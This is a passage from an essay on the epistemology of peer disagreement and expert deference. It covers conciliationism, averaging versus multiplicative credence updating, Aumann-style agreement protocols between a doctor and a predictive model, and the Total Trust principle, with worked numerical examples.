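David Enoch replies that people cannot treat their own beliefs as they treat their watches. Anyone considering a question has to start from what she already believes, so someone who thinks Horse A won weighs the fact that it won against her friend's belief that Horse B did. Enoch agrees that she should become less confident about the race, but he thinks she may also lower her opinion of her friend's reliability more than her opinion of her own. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, objects that this counts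 the disagreement twice, once as evidence about the race and once as evidence about the friend.

Justin's objection is weak, since one observation can bear on two things. If a thermometer shows 40 degrees on a day that seemed mild, its owner may reasonably conclude both that it is warmer than she thought and that the thermometer may be faulty. The trouble with Enoch's position is that it treats the two people differently. If one of them thought beforehand that they were equally reliable, the disagreement should lower her opinion of both equally. Lowering her opinion of the other person more than of herself leads to the result Elga calls absurd. Enoch accepts that result because he thinks avoiding it would mean trusting our own faculties only as far as their track record supports, which would soon lead to scepticism.

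### Setting the disputed reasoning aside

If the first diner could dismiss her friend's answer by reasoning "It's $43, so my friend must have made a mistake," she would never have to change her mind. Conciliationists therefore defend an independence principle, under which your reasons for discounting a peer's opinion must not depend on the reasoning that led you to your own.

Justin illustrates the principle with a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her co-pilot points out that at their altitude they risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs this kind of calculation but leaves pilots feeling clear-headed. Pilots with hypoxia get the right answer only half the time. She can't dismiss the warning because she feels certain about the fuel, since she would feel certain even if she had hypoxia. If she is normally right 99% of the time and puts the risk of hypoxia at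 40%, her confidence should fall to about 79%. Philosophers call the warning higher-order evidence because it is evidence about how well she has reasoned, not about how much fuel she has.

Some disagreements seem to call for an exception. If the second diner had said that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, the first could surely ignore her. But the first diner's obvious reason for ignoring her, that no share can exceed the total, is also her reason for thinking that $450 is wrong. Christensen answers that the first diner can appeal to a fact about the reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, namely that she has checked her answer by a method that almost never fails and her friend apparently hasn't.

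Elga's answer is more general. Before doing the sum, the diner should ask how likely she is to be right if she and her friend disagree and she finds her friend's answer absurd. Most people would say "very likely," and on Elga's view she should be that confident when it happens. But if her friend finds her answer equally absurd, and each has had to concede half of their past disputes of this kind, she should be only 50% confident.

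Being very sure that $450 is wrong isn't enough to justify the diner in ignoring it, as Christensen shows with a lottery example. A friend holds one of a million tickets, and each ticket has three numbers on it that add up to its entry in the draw. You add them in your head, find that the total doesn't match the winning number, and are almost certain that she has lost. She adds them and announces that she has won. Your confidence was rational, but it should now drop a long way. Suppose each of you gets one sum in a hundred wrong, and a wrong total is equally likely to be any of a million numbers. If she has won, a one-in-a-million ticket came up and you made a mistake. If she has lost, she made a mistake and her wrong total happened to match the winning number, which is also a one-in-a-million chance. These are equally likely, so you should be about 50% confident that she has won.

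Kelly raises a harder case for the principle, and Justin retells it with two magazine editors. One of them, who normally knows as much history as the other, announces that the Black Death never happened. His colleague obviously shouldn't give his view equal weight, and her natural reason is that she has overwhelming evidence that it did happen. Christensen replies that she also has independent reasons. Informed people hardly ever make an honest mistake about something so well known, so he is more likely to be joking, lying or paying off a bet. Justin proposes narrowing the principle to exclude only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. If the two are peers about common historical knowledge, she may not use that knowledge against him, but she may use a magazine article that only she has read. The right answer then depends on whether he has read the article, which shouldn't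 matter. Justin concedes in a footnote that the problem returns if he has, and Christensen's reply seems better.

Part of the difficulty is that "peer" can mean more than one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who thinks Taylor is as likely as he is to judge correctly whether global warming is happening, but who is also 95% confident that if Taylor denied it, Taylor would be wrong. The encyclopedia calls Taylor his likelihood peer but not his conditional peer. However, he arrives at the 95% after making up his own mind about global warming, so he may be relying on the reasoning that the independence principle excludes. Elga also asks who would be right if the two disagreed, but he wants the question answered without that reasoning.

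### Does the original evidence still count?

Kelly thinks that the equal weight view neglects the evidence the two people started with. *Asymmetries in Peer Disagreement* (2009), a blog post, illustrates the issue with a case from Christensen. Two peers, Right and Wrong, study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. Right arrives at 0.2 and Wrong at 0.8. If they compare answers and split the difference, both move to 0.5, and they seem to end up equally reasonable although only Right read the evidence correctly.

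On Kelly's total evidence view, what the two peers should believe depends on both the original evidence and the fact that they disagree. The original evidence still favours 0.2, so both should presumably end up somewhere below 0.5, which requires Wrong to move much further than Right.

A conciliationist can answer that the two editors, diners or forecasters can't tell which of them is Right. Wrong also thinks the evidence supports his figure, so if he tries to follow Kelly's advice he will stay near 0.8. Kelly could reply that a theory of what the evidence supports doesn't have to be a set of instructions as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man who hears a bump in the night and irrationally concludes there is an intruder, although he owns five pets. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and infers that the intruder is downstairs. His response to the search is reasonable, but the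 belief he ends up with isn't. Similarly, Wrong may respond reasonably to the disagreement by moving to 0.5 and still have a belief that rests partly on a misreading of the evidence. If so, conciliationists don't have to say that splitting the difference makes him as reasonable as Right.

Kelly also argues that the equal weight view commits its defenders to uniqueness, the thesis that Dogramaci and Horowitz defend. Suppose we have the same evidence, my credence in a hypothesis is 0.7, yours is slightly lower, and we each recognise that the other's credence is also reasonable. Neither of us seems to have a reason to change our credence. A defender of equal weight can use uniqueness to deny that this situation is possible, but Kelly thinks uniqueness is implausible for credences this precise.

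Christensen tries to show that the relaxed attitude is less attractive when something depends on it. Two doctors have studied the same patient. One has a credence of 0.65 in theory A and 0.35 in theory B, and the other has the reverse, because one cares more about simplicity and the other about fit with the data. Theory A calls for an excruciating treatment. It would be strange for the first doctor to admit that her colleague's opinion has just as much support as hers and prescribe that treatment anyway. Justin adds that conciliationists don't need to settle whether both doctors are rational. They need only assume that the doctors are equally likely to be accurate, since A and B cannot both be true. This seems correct, and it greatly weakens Kelly's argument, except when the difference is so small that neither person has reason to think a mistake has occurred.

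Jennifer Lackey's justificationist view tries to explain why you should sometimes give way to a peer and sometimes hold firm. She thinks you should weigh how well justified your belief is against how confident you are that the other person is a peer. Suppose you work out in your head that each person's share of a dinner bill is $43, and a friend with an excellent record gets a different figure. Your belief is only moderately well justified, so you should give way. But if a colleague counting who will attend a conference denies that two and two make four, your belief is so well justified that you should conclude something is wrong with him. Lackey adds that you know more about yourself than about him, for instance that you are sincere and have not taken any drugs.

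Lackey's view gives plausible answers at both extremes, but Christensen's lottery case counts against it if "well justified" just means "very probable." Justin raises a similar objection: the pilot might dismiss a moderate risk of hypoxia because her belief about the fuel seemed so well supported. Lackey could answer that the warning undermines this support, but she would then have to say how much justification is left once the pilot takes the warning into account. To do that, she would need something like the independence principle, which she rejects.

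All of these views treat a peer's disagreement mainly as a sign that you may have reasoned badly. Chen and Worsnip argue that it is also ordinary evidence about the question in dispute, like a reliable person's testimony. They think philosophers overlooked this and so underestimated how hard conciliation is to resist. A steadfast philosopher who denies that higher-order evidence should affect our beliefs still has to explain why a reliable friend's "It's $45" isn't evidence for $45.

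### Is conciliation spineless or self-defeating?

Intelligent and well-informed people disagree about abortion, free will and the existence of God. If the equal weight view requires everyone to suspend judgment about all such questions, many philosophers would consider that a reason to reject it. Peter van Inwagen has said that he knows of no philosopher willing to be that sceptical about philosophy.

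Elga replies that people have fewer peers than they think. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain dying infants, and how much rights matter in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these questions. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she does not expect Beth to be right about it, and the equal weight view does not require her to treat Beth as a peer.

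The obvious response is that Ann should also set aside her views on all the related questions, since Beth disputes those too. Elga says that there would then no longer be a fact about how reliable Ann considers Beth. Ann may think highly of Beth's judgment in mathematics and film, but whether she thinks skill at mathematics predicts skill at ethics depends partly on the ethical views she has set aside.

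This lets Ann avoid suspending judgment, but Beth can discount Ann by the same reasoning, so people have the least reason to learn from each other when they most need to. Elga denies that he is recommending a closed mind. He says Ann should still listen to Beth's arguments, and people who share most of their outlook but differ on abortion should still move a good deal toward each other's views. He adds that his view calls for much more deference than most people show. Suspending judgment also might not be so bad. If Ann has no reason that Beth would accept for thinking herself more reliable, perhaps she should be less sure of her politics.

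The other well-known objection is that conciliationism undermines itself. Many philosophers who seem to be peers of Elga and Christensen reject it, so if conciliationists should suspend judgment when peers disagree with them, they should suspend judgment about conciliationism. Dixon argued in *No Hope for Conciliationism* (2024) that any defence will face the same problem, because peers will dispute its premises too.

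Justin replies that the argument works only if disagreement always requires people to suspend judgment. If they adjust their credences by degrees, a conciliationist might remain fairly confident. Suppose ten peers consider the view, eight with a credence of 0.8 and two with a credence of 0.1. The average is 0.66, so they can all still think the view is more likely true than false. This reply works only if enough philosophers favor conciliationism, and Justin himself describes its reception as "largely negative." Elga later argued that a conciliatory rule should not apply to disputes about disagreement itself, which can look like special pleading. Conciliationists might do better to concede that they shouldn't be very confident. Their view could be true even if nobody is now entitled to be sure of it, and the same goes for most philosophical views.

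### Why agreement should raise confidence

Agreement is evidence too, though philosophers have written much more about disagreement. Justin gives an example that shows this, although he uses it for another purpose. Two copy-editors count the mistakes in a series of articles. In 80% of cases they agree and are right, in 10% they agree and are wrong, and in 10% they disagree and each is right half the time. Before comparing notes, each editor is right 85% of the time. (Justin gives 80%, which omits the cases in which only she is right.) Her confidence should fall to 50% if she learns that they disagree, and rise to 80/90, or about 89%, if she learns that they agree. The rise is small because the two so often make the same mistake.

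It is much larger if the errors are independent, as in the earlier example of two people who each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. There are four possibilities:

| | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both right | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Both wrong | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Only the first right | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Only the second right | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |

If two sources are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, they agree 82% of the time: both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. When they agree, they are right about 99% of the time (0.81/0.82), so a second source that agrees with the first cuts the risk of error from one in ten to about one in eighty. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. If a third source of the same kind then breaks the tie, the majority is right with probability 90%, because the first two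 answers together favor neither side.

One objection to the equal weight view is that if you have 99 peers, your own careful thinking seems to count for only a hundredth of the total. Elga accepts this. If 99 people as good at arithmetic as you each did a sum separately and got the same answer, you should believe them even if you got a different one. He notes that it matters how independently they worked.

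### Averaging and multiplying

Peers often report credences, not just a yes or a no. The natural way to give these credences equal weight is to average them. In one of Kelly's examples, an agnostic has a credence of 0.5 that God exists and an atheist has 0.1. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.3.

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, argue that averaging is a poor rule. Suppose two people watch a close race and each has a credence of 0.8 that Horse A won. When they learn that they agree, both should become more confident, but averaging would leave them at 0.8. Averaging can also make people less confident when they should become more so. In an example from Christensen, a doctor who knows how easily she makes mistakes is 97% confident that she has calculated the right dose, and would be more confident without that knowledge. An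 equally qualified colleague does the calculation separately and is 96% confident in the same dose. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, even though her colleague has confirmed her answer.

Averaging also gives different results depending on the order in which people meet. Someone with a credence of 0.3 who talks first to a peer at 0.5 and then to one at 0.8 ends up at 0.6. If she meets them in the opposite order, she ends up at 0.525.

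Easwaran and colleagues propose a multiplicative rule instead. If two peers have credences p and q, both should move to

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, because combining two credences means multiplying their odds. A credence of 0.8 is the same as odds of 4 to 1 in favour, so two peers at 0.8 get odds of 16 to 1, which is a credence of 0.94. The two doctors get odds of more than 700 to 1, or a credence above 0.998. The person who meets peers at 0.5 and 0.8 ends up at about 0.63, whichever peer they meet first.

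| Credences | Average | Multiplicative rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last pair helps explain why averaging seemed plausible for so long. Philosophers usually discuss peers who are equally confident of opposite answers, and in that case averaging and the multiplicative rule give the same result. The multiplicative rule also keeps the appeal of equal weight, because its result depends only on the two credences, not on whose they are.

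Easwaran and colleagues derive the rule from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising credences on new evidence. Under the theorem, you multiply your odds by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the evidence is your peer's credence, q. Suppose you think the chance of her reporting q is proportional to q if the claim is true and to 1 − q if it is false. Then the ratio is q/(1 − q), which is her odds. A peer with a credence of 0.5 doesn't change yours, because her odds are 1 to 1.

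According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, agreement should probably raise your confidence, provided the people who agree with you were more confident than you were. The example of the doctors shows that this condition is too strict. A colleague slightly less confident than you can still give you good reason to be more confident, as long as her confidence is on the same side of 0.5 as yours and her errors are independent of yours.

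This last condition is essential. If two friends have each read the same forecast of an 80% chance of rain, they should stay at 80% when they compare notes, but the rule would wrongly take them to 94%. People who share all their evidence can still benefit from the rule if they doubt their own reasoning. The doctors may have read the same chart, but a slip in one doctor's calculation does not make a slip in the other's more likely. So it helps to ask a peer why she isn't certain. If she is unsure because the evidence is thin, and you have the same evidence, her agreement adds little.

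The rule also goes wrong when 0.5 is not a neutral starting point. Suppose a disease affects one person in a hundred, and two doctors run independent tests on a patient. Each test raises the doctor's credence from 0.01 to 0.4. Both doctors have found strong evidence for the disease, and together their results justify a credence of about 0.98. But the rule combines 0.4 and 0.4 into about 0.31, because it treats any credence below 0.5 as evidence against the disease. Easwaran and colleagues offer a more general version that allows other neutral points, and they present the simple version only as a useful shortcut.

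*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) builds on a proof by Franz Dietrich that, for opinions about objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to yours. Say you have seen a bent coin land heads in three tosses out of four, and I have seen it land heads in six out of ten. If we both began with no preference among its possible biases and now multiply our opinions, we will have the same beliefs as someone who saw nine heads in fourteen tosses, without either of us having to describe what we saw. The paper also uses the rule to criticise the social argument for uniqueness, the kind that Dogramaci and Horowitz based on the benefits of shared standards.

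### Talking until they agree

People can also keep talking, each revising her credence after hearing the other's latest one. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people's credences must be equal, however different their private information, if three conditions hold. They must have a common prior, meaning that they had the same credences before either of them learned anything privately. They must revise those credences by Bayes' theorem without mistakes. Their present credences must also be common knowledge, so that each knows the other's, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end.

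An example shows how talking can bring this about. Someone draws a ball at random from nine balls numbered 1 to 9, and the question is whether it is 3 or 4. Alice learns only whether the number is in the range 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns only whether it is in the range 1–4, in the range 5–8, or is 9. Each knows what sort of information the other has. The ball drawn is number 1.

1. Alice knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, so she says "one third."
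2. This doesn't help Bob, because Alice would have said the same if her range were 4–6. He knows that the number is between 1 and 4, and says "one half."
3. Alice says "one third" again.
4. Now Bob learns something. If Alice's range were 4–6, his "one half" would have told her that the ball was number 4, and she would have been certain. So her range must be 1–3, and Bob says "one third" too.

They never split the difference. Bob moves all the way to Alice's figure, because her refusal to move told him what she knew.

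Ordinary people seldom meet Aumann's assumptions. Two friends who still disagree after a long and honest conversation may have started from different priors, and the theorem gives no rule for which of them should give way. It also gives no estimate of how long agreement will take. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that it need not take long. Two people who meet Aumann's assumptions can bring their credences within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging at most a constant times 1/(ε²δ) messages, no matter how complicated the subject is.

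Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, obtain the same kind of bound without assuming that anyone is perfectly rational. They imagine a doctor and a predictive model making forecasts about a long series of patients. The model was trained on data from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor notices things that are hard to record as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. For each patient, the doctor and the model take turns giving a forecast between 0 and 1 until their forecasts are within ε of each other, and then the outcome is revealed to both.

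Instead of full rationality, Collina and colleagues require a property they call conversation calibration. The model is conversation-calibrated if, among all patients for whom the doctor said 0.5 in the second round and the model answered 0.7 in the third, 70% turn out to have the disease, and if the share with the disease also matches the model's number for every other pair of numbers and every round in which it replies. The doctor's replies have to meet the same standard. This is a much weaker requirement than Aumann's, because the doctor and the model need no common prior, and each reply has to be right on average given only the other's last number, not the whole conversation.

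The property guarantees that every round of disagreement makes the forecasts more accurate. If 70% of the patients in the example have the disease, the doctor's 0.5 was too low by 0.2 on average. Replacing it with 0.7 reduces the mean squared error, a measure of inaccuracy, by 0.2², or 0.04. Similarly, any reply that differs from the previous number by more than ε reduces the error for those patients by more than ε². If a fraction δ of conversations are still going after K rounds, the error averaged over all patients has fallen by at least about Kδε². It cannot fall by more than 1, so K can be at most about 1/(ε²δ).

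If ε and δ are both 0.1, this comes to 1/(0.01 × 0.1), or 1,000. For at least 90% of patients, the doctor's and the model's forecasts come within 0.1 of each other in at most 1,000 rounds. That is more rounds than any doctor would go through for one patient, but it is a loose upper limit. If the opening forecasts are no worse than always forecasting 0.5, the error starts at 0.25 or less, and the same reasoning gives a limit of 250 rounds.

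They can finish sooner if they exchange only recommended actions, such as which treatment to give. They then agree when each thinks the other's recommendation is within ε of the best one, on a scale of benefit from 0 to 1. Each round of disagreement raises the average benefit in proportion to ε instead of ε², so the limit is 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 for the same values.

Collina and colleagues also provide an efficient method for making any predictive model approximately conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to. They have no such method for the doctor, who must meet the standard on her own, and Elga remarks that most people change their views too little when others disagree. The guarantee also covers only long series of similar cases with known outcomes, which doctors and weather forecasters have but people who disagree about free will lack.

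### Agreement without shared knowledge

Even perfect Bayesians can agree and still miss what they would have known by sharing their information. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case. Alice and Bob each see the result of a separate coin toss and want to know whether the results match. Alice learns nothing about this from her own toss, so she says "one half," and so does Bob. They agree immediately and the conversation ends, although they would have been certain if either had said "heads" or "tails."

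The 2025 paper gives a condition under which this cannot happen. It concerns a set of prediction rules that use both people's information, such as all weighted sums of their clues. Whenever some rule in the set does better than always guessing the average, at least one person must have a rule based on her own information alone that also does better, if only slightly. The coin case fails the condition because each person's toss is useless without the other's. If the condition holds and each person makes the best use of her own information at every stage of the conversation, their final forecasts are at least about as accurate as the best rule in the set. For two perfect Bayesians with a common prior, the paper shows that the forecast they agree on is always at least as accurate as the best weighted sum of their clues.

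This condition seems reasonable in many medical cases. A worrying scan and a worrying physical examination are each evidence of disease, and together they are stronger evidence. The condition is less reasonable when one person's information determines what the other's means, as when one has a coded message and the other has the key.

When the condition fails, a great deal can be lost. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, August 2026) describes a game in which Alice and Bob each receive a random digit from 0 to 9 and have to name the last digit of the sum. They win a prize if they are right, and the prize is slightly larger if the correct answer is 0. Every answer seems equally likely to each of them, so both recommend 0 for the larger prize. They agree at once, and neither will learn anything or change their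 mind however long they keep exchanging recommendations. They win one time in ten, but could have won every time if either had told the other their digit.

Agreement can also come too early. In another of their games, Alice and Bob receive whole numbers, say from 1 to 100, that are either equal or differ by one, and they must decide which. The odds favor "different" for anyone whose number is not at either end of the range. Suppose both have 50. They immediately agree on "different," and they are wrong. If they keep repeating their recommendations, each "different" rules out the numbers at the ends of the remaining range, so they eventually correct the mistake, but this takes about fifty rounds. Bedaywi and colleagues point out that one word each, "odd" or "even," would have been enough, since numbers that differ by at most one are equal exactly when both are odd or both are even.

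## When should another's judgment replace your own?

Alice and Bob, like the diners and the doctors, are roughly equals, but a patient with a heart murmur is not her cardiologist's equal. If the patient multiplied her odds by the cardiologist's, her guess would count as much as the diagnosis, so it seems better for her simply to adopt the cardiologist's opinion.

A theory of deference also has to cover opinions you have not heard yet. You can defer to tomorrow's weather forecast today, because you already have a view about how likely rain is if the forecast is 80%, and how likely it is if the forecast is 20%. Deference is therefore a relation between your credences and an expert's, which you may not know. You may not know who the expert is either, if all you have is a description such as "the best heart doctor in this hospital." *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021)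 uses "expert" for anything that deserves this kind of deference, including objective chances and your own evidence.

### Copying the expert

The traditional principle is Reflection: on the supposition that the expert has certain opinions, have those opinions yourself. If π stands for your credences and P for the expert's, whatever they are, then for any claim q,

π(q | P(q) = x) = x.

If you think the forecaster is as likely to say 80% as 20%, your own estimate should be 50% now and should change to whichever figure she gives.

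Reflection fails when the expert is modest, meaning she is not certain that she is the expert. Suppose you don't know which of two doctors, Adams or Brown, is better. Adams has a credence of 0.7 that she is the better doctor, Brown has a credence of 0.4 that Adams is, and you know both figures.

1. Suppose you learn that the better doctor, whoever she is, has a credence of 0.7 in "Adams is the better doctor."
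2. Only Adams has that credence, so Adams must be the better doctor, and your own credence should be 1.
3. But Reflection requires you to adopt the better doctor's credence, which is 0.7.

You cannot do both. The same conflict arises for any expert who doubts herself even slightly, so you can follow Reflection only if you are certain that the expert has no such doubts. The gap can also be wider than in this example. In *Evidence*, Dorst imagines that you and Imani are the only two candidates for being the expert. Imani is certain that she is the expert, and you are 50% confident that she is. If you learn that the expert is 50% confident that Imani is the expert, then the expert is you, and your confidence that Imani is the expert should fall to 0.

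A doctor's doubts about her own judgment affect her diagnosis, so finding out which doctor is better can matter even to patients who only want to know about their hearts. Suppose Adams would be 90% confident of heart disease if she were sure that she was a better doctor than Brown, and 40% confident if she were sure that Brown was better. She is 70% confident that she is the better doctor, so her overall confidence in heart disease is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. If you then learn that she is the better doctor, you know something that she didn't when she settled on 75%, and 90% looks like the better figure.

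Modesty is not a sign of a poor expert either. Dorst argues that anyone who takes disagreement seriously has to be modest, or unsure whether their confidence fits the evidence. Suppose you and a colleague look at two spoons, and you are confident that the top one is longer, but she is less confident. If you were certain that the evidence warranted your confidence, you would conclude that she had misjudged it, and you would learn nothing about the spoons from her opinion. Most philosophers think her disagreement should make you less confident. If they are right, you must have been unsure whether you had judged the evidence correctly. A steadfast philosopher can reject this argument only by denying that the disagreement matters.

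### An expert who is always wrong

Several philosophers have repaired Reflection by having you defer to what the expert would think if she knew what you know. Under New Reflection, supposing that the expert has certain opinions, you should hold the opinions she would have if she learned that those opinions were the expert's. If Adams learned that she was the better doctor, she would be certain of it and would raise her confidence in heart disease from 75% to 90%, so you should adopt both opinions. Elga similarly advises that when an adviser lacks some of your evidence, you should believe what she would believe if she had it. He calls this treating her as a guru.

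New Reflection allows modesty, but Dorst and colleagues show that it also allows you to defer to someone you know to be wrong. In their example, Adams and Brown each have a credence of 0.8 that the other is the better doctor, and you have a credence of 0.5 in each. The better doctor, whichever she is, is therefore 80% confident of the wrong answer. But your credences still satisfy New Reflection. If you learned that the better doctor had a credence of only 0.2 that Adams is better, you would conclude that the better doctor is Adams, and so would Adams if she learned the same thing.

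Now suppose you can bet $1 at even odds on which doctor is better. If you choose for yourself, you can expect to break even. If you let the better doctor choose for you, she will bet on her colleague and you will lose $1. It would be odd to call this deference. You could still learn the answer from her opinion, but only by reversing it.

Dorst and colleagues concede that such a case may be impossible for some kinds of expert, such as objective chances. But they argue that a theory of deference should rule out deferring to these doctors on this question, and New Reflection doesn't.

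### Total Trust

The replacement that Dorst and colleagues propose, Total Trust, concerns estimates. Your estimate of a quantity is the average of the values it might take, weighted by how likely you think each value is. Under Total Trust, given that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least some number t, your estimate should be at least t too. If E stands for the expert's estimate, whatever it is, and E with the subscript π for yours, then for every quantity X and every number t,

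E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Credences are a special case, because a credence in a claim is an estimate of a quantity that equals 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The principle also implies that your estimate should be at most t, given that the expert's estimate is at most t.

The two pairs of doctors now get different answers. Suppose you are 50% confident that Adams is the better doctor. In the first pair, if you learn that the better doctor's credence in Adams is at least 0.7, you can infer that she is Adams. Your own credence then rises to 1, which is above 0.7. The condition also holds at the other thresholds, so you can totally trust the better doctor even though she is modest. In the second pair, if you learn that the better doctor's credence in Adams is at least 0.8, you can infer that she is Brown. Your credence in Adams then falls to 0, so Total Trust fails, as it should.

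Replacing "exactly" with "at least" helps because the expert herself expects well-founded credences to be higher when a claim is true. If she learned that the expert's credence was at least 0.7, this could plausibly only support the claim, so you can expect her to stay at or above 0.7. If she learned that it was exactly 0.7, she might also learn that it was lower than she expected, which would be evidence against the claim, as it was in Imani's case.

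Dorst and colleagues also work out which experts can deserve total trust. Each possible expert's opinion must be an average of the opinion she would hold if she learned that she was the expert and the opinions of the other possible experts. Adams's credence of 0.7 in herself qualifies because it lies halfway between 1, her credence if she learned that she was the expert, and Brown's 0.4. In the second pair, Adams's credence in herself is 0.2, which doesn't lie between 1 and Brown's 0.8. Your own opinion must also be an average of the possible experts' opinions, so in the first case it has to be between 0.4 and 0.7. An expert who has reasoned well may keep her own conclusion, adopt a consensus with her colleagues, or settle anywhere in between, so these conditions are compatible with both sides of the dispute about peers.

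### Letting the expert decide

Total Trust is defined in terms of estimates, but it is equivalent to a condition about decisions. You totally trust an expert if and only if, for any decision you might face, you would be at least as willing to let her make it for you as to make it yourself without hearing her opinion. Dorst and colleagues compare this to giving someone power of attorney. The condition assumes that the expert would act in your interest, using her own probabilities but your goals.

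With two options, the reason is simple. Let X be the value of the first option minus the value of the second. The expert chooses the first option when her estimate of X is at least 0. If you totally trust her, learning this makes your own estimate at least 0 too, so you have no reason to object. The same goes when she chooses the second. (The proof takes more work with more than two options.) Conversely, suppose Total Trust fails because you would value a gamble at only $8 even after learning that she values it at $10 or more. Then you should not let her choose between the gamble and a sure amount just under $10. She would take the gamble exactly when she values it at $10 or more, and in those cases you would rather have the money.

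Dorst had proposed a version of Trust that covered only claims, not quantities in general, and conjectured that it was equivalent to letting the expert decide. A computer search found a counterexample with three possibilities, in which your credences are 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A gamble pays 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. You expect to lose about a quarter of a point, but every possible expert expects to gain and would take the gamble for you. You trust these experts about every claim, including claims that depend on other claims, but you still shouldn't let them decide for you.

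Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if everyone expects her own estimate to score better than any other estimate she could name. Squared error qualifies, but distance from the truth does not. If you are 70% confident of rain and report a probability r, your expected distance from the truth is 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, or 0.7 − 0.4r. This is smallest when r is 1, so you would expect to score better by reporting certainty than by reporting your actual estimate of 0.7.

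The word "every" matters, as an example adapted from Dorst and colleagues shows. You think there is a 20% chance that your boiler has a fault. A mechanic is always certain of a fault when there is one, but she is still 40% confident of one when the boiler is fine. Your expected squared error is 0.16 and hers is 0.128, so by that measure she is the better judge. Suppose a repair costs $30 and prevents $100 of damage if there is a fault. The mechanic will order it every time, since her credence never falls below 40%, but by your estimate this loses $10 on average. A better average score is not enough reason to let someone make a particular decision, because that decision may depend on the range of probabilities where she is least reliable.

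### A forecaster you trust but do not copy

People rarely defer to anyone about everything. A weather forecaster may know much more than you about tomorrow's rain but nothing about your marriage. If you restrict Total Trust to a single question, it differs from Reflection even when the expert has no doubts about herself.

Suppose a forecaster gives one of four probabilities of rain, and you expect her next 200 forecasts to turn out like this:

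| Her forecast | Days | Days with rain | Your credence once you hear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 75% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 25% | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| 0% | 40 | 0 | 0% |

It rains on 80 of the 200 days, so your credence before you hear a forecast is 40%. On the 60 days when she says at least 75%, it rains 45 times, or exactly 75% of the time. On the 140 days when she says at most 25%, it rains 35 times, or exactly 25% of the time. So you totally trust her about rain, but you don't copy her, because when she says 75% you believe 70%.

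Now someone offers you a daily bet that pays $28 if it rains and costs $72 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking only on days when rain is more than 72% likely.

- If you decide without the forecast, you always refuse and make nothing.
- If you let the forecaster decide, she takes the bet on 60 days, wins $1,260, loses $1,080 and leaves you $180 ahead.
- If you hear the forecast and then decide for yourself, you take the bet only when she says 100%, and make $280.

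The forecaster's judgment is better than your initial one, but your judgment after hearing hers is better than both. The difference may disappear at other stakes, but on any bet that depends only on rain, letting her decide is never worse than deciding without the forecast.

This can't happen if you trust an expert on every question and she has no doubts about herself, because Total Trust and Reflection then coincide. The difference lies in bets that depend on her forecast as well as the weather. Suppose the same bet is cancelled unless she says exactly 75%. She would accept it, and over her 50 forecasts of 75% you would lose $100. You shouldn't let her decide whether to take that bet, but you can still trust her about rain. In a similar case from Dorst and colleagues, the expert says 60% and you believe 50%.

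### Replacing your reasons or weighing them

Philosophers who write about authority ask whether your own reasons still count once you know what an expert thinks. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's orders replace a person's own reasons about what to do, and Zagzebski extended this to belief. On her preemption thesis, an authority's belief in a claim p gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p" (quoted in Jäger 2022, *Epistemic Authority*). The opposing view is that an expert's opinion is strong evidence, which you should weigh with everything else you know.

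The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose an expert answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, you answer 70% correctly, and your errors are independent of hers. Over 100 questions, you will disagree on about 34, and she will be right on about 27 of those. If you always follow her, you will get about 90 right. If you overrule her in a random half of your disagreements, you will get about 80. Raz concluded that you can match the expert's record only if you let her judgment replace yours completely.

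Critics answer that you could overrule her only when you are certain she has made a mistake, rather than at random. But if you can reliably spot her mistakes on some kind of question, you are the better judge of it, and defenders of preemption don't claim that you should defer to her on such questions.

The track-record argument is convincing for yes-or-no answers but much less so for credences. If you only had to say whether it would rain, you would be right on 120 of the 200 days on your own and on 150 by following the forecaster. Adjusting her 75% to 70% wouldn't change any of your answers, but it would change which bets you should take. A defender of preemption can fairly reply that you make the adjustment because you know she is overconfident, which is a fact about her and not about the weather. But then replacing your reasons about the weather doesn't always mean adopting her opinion.

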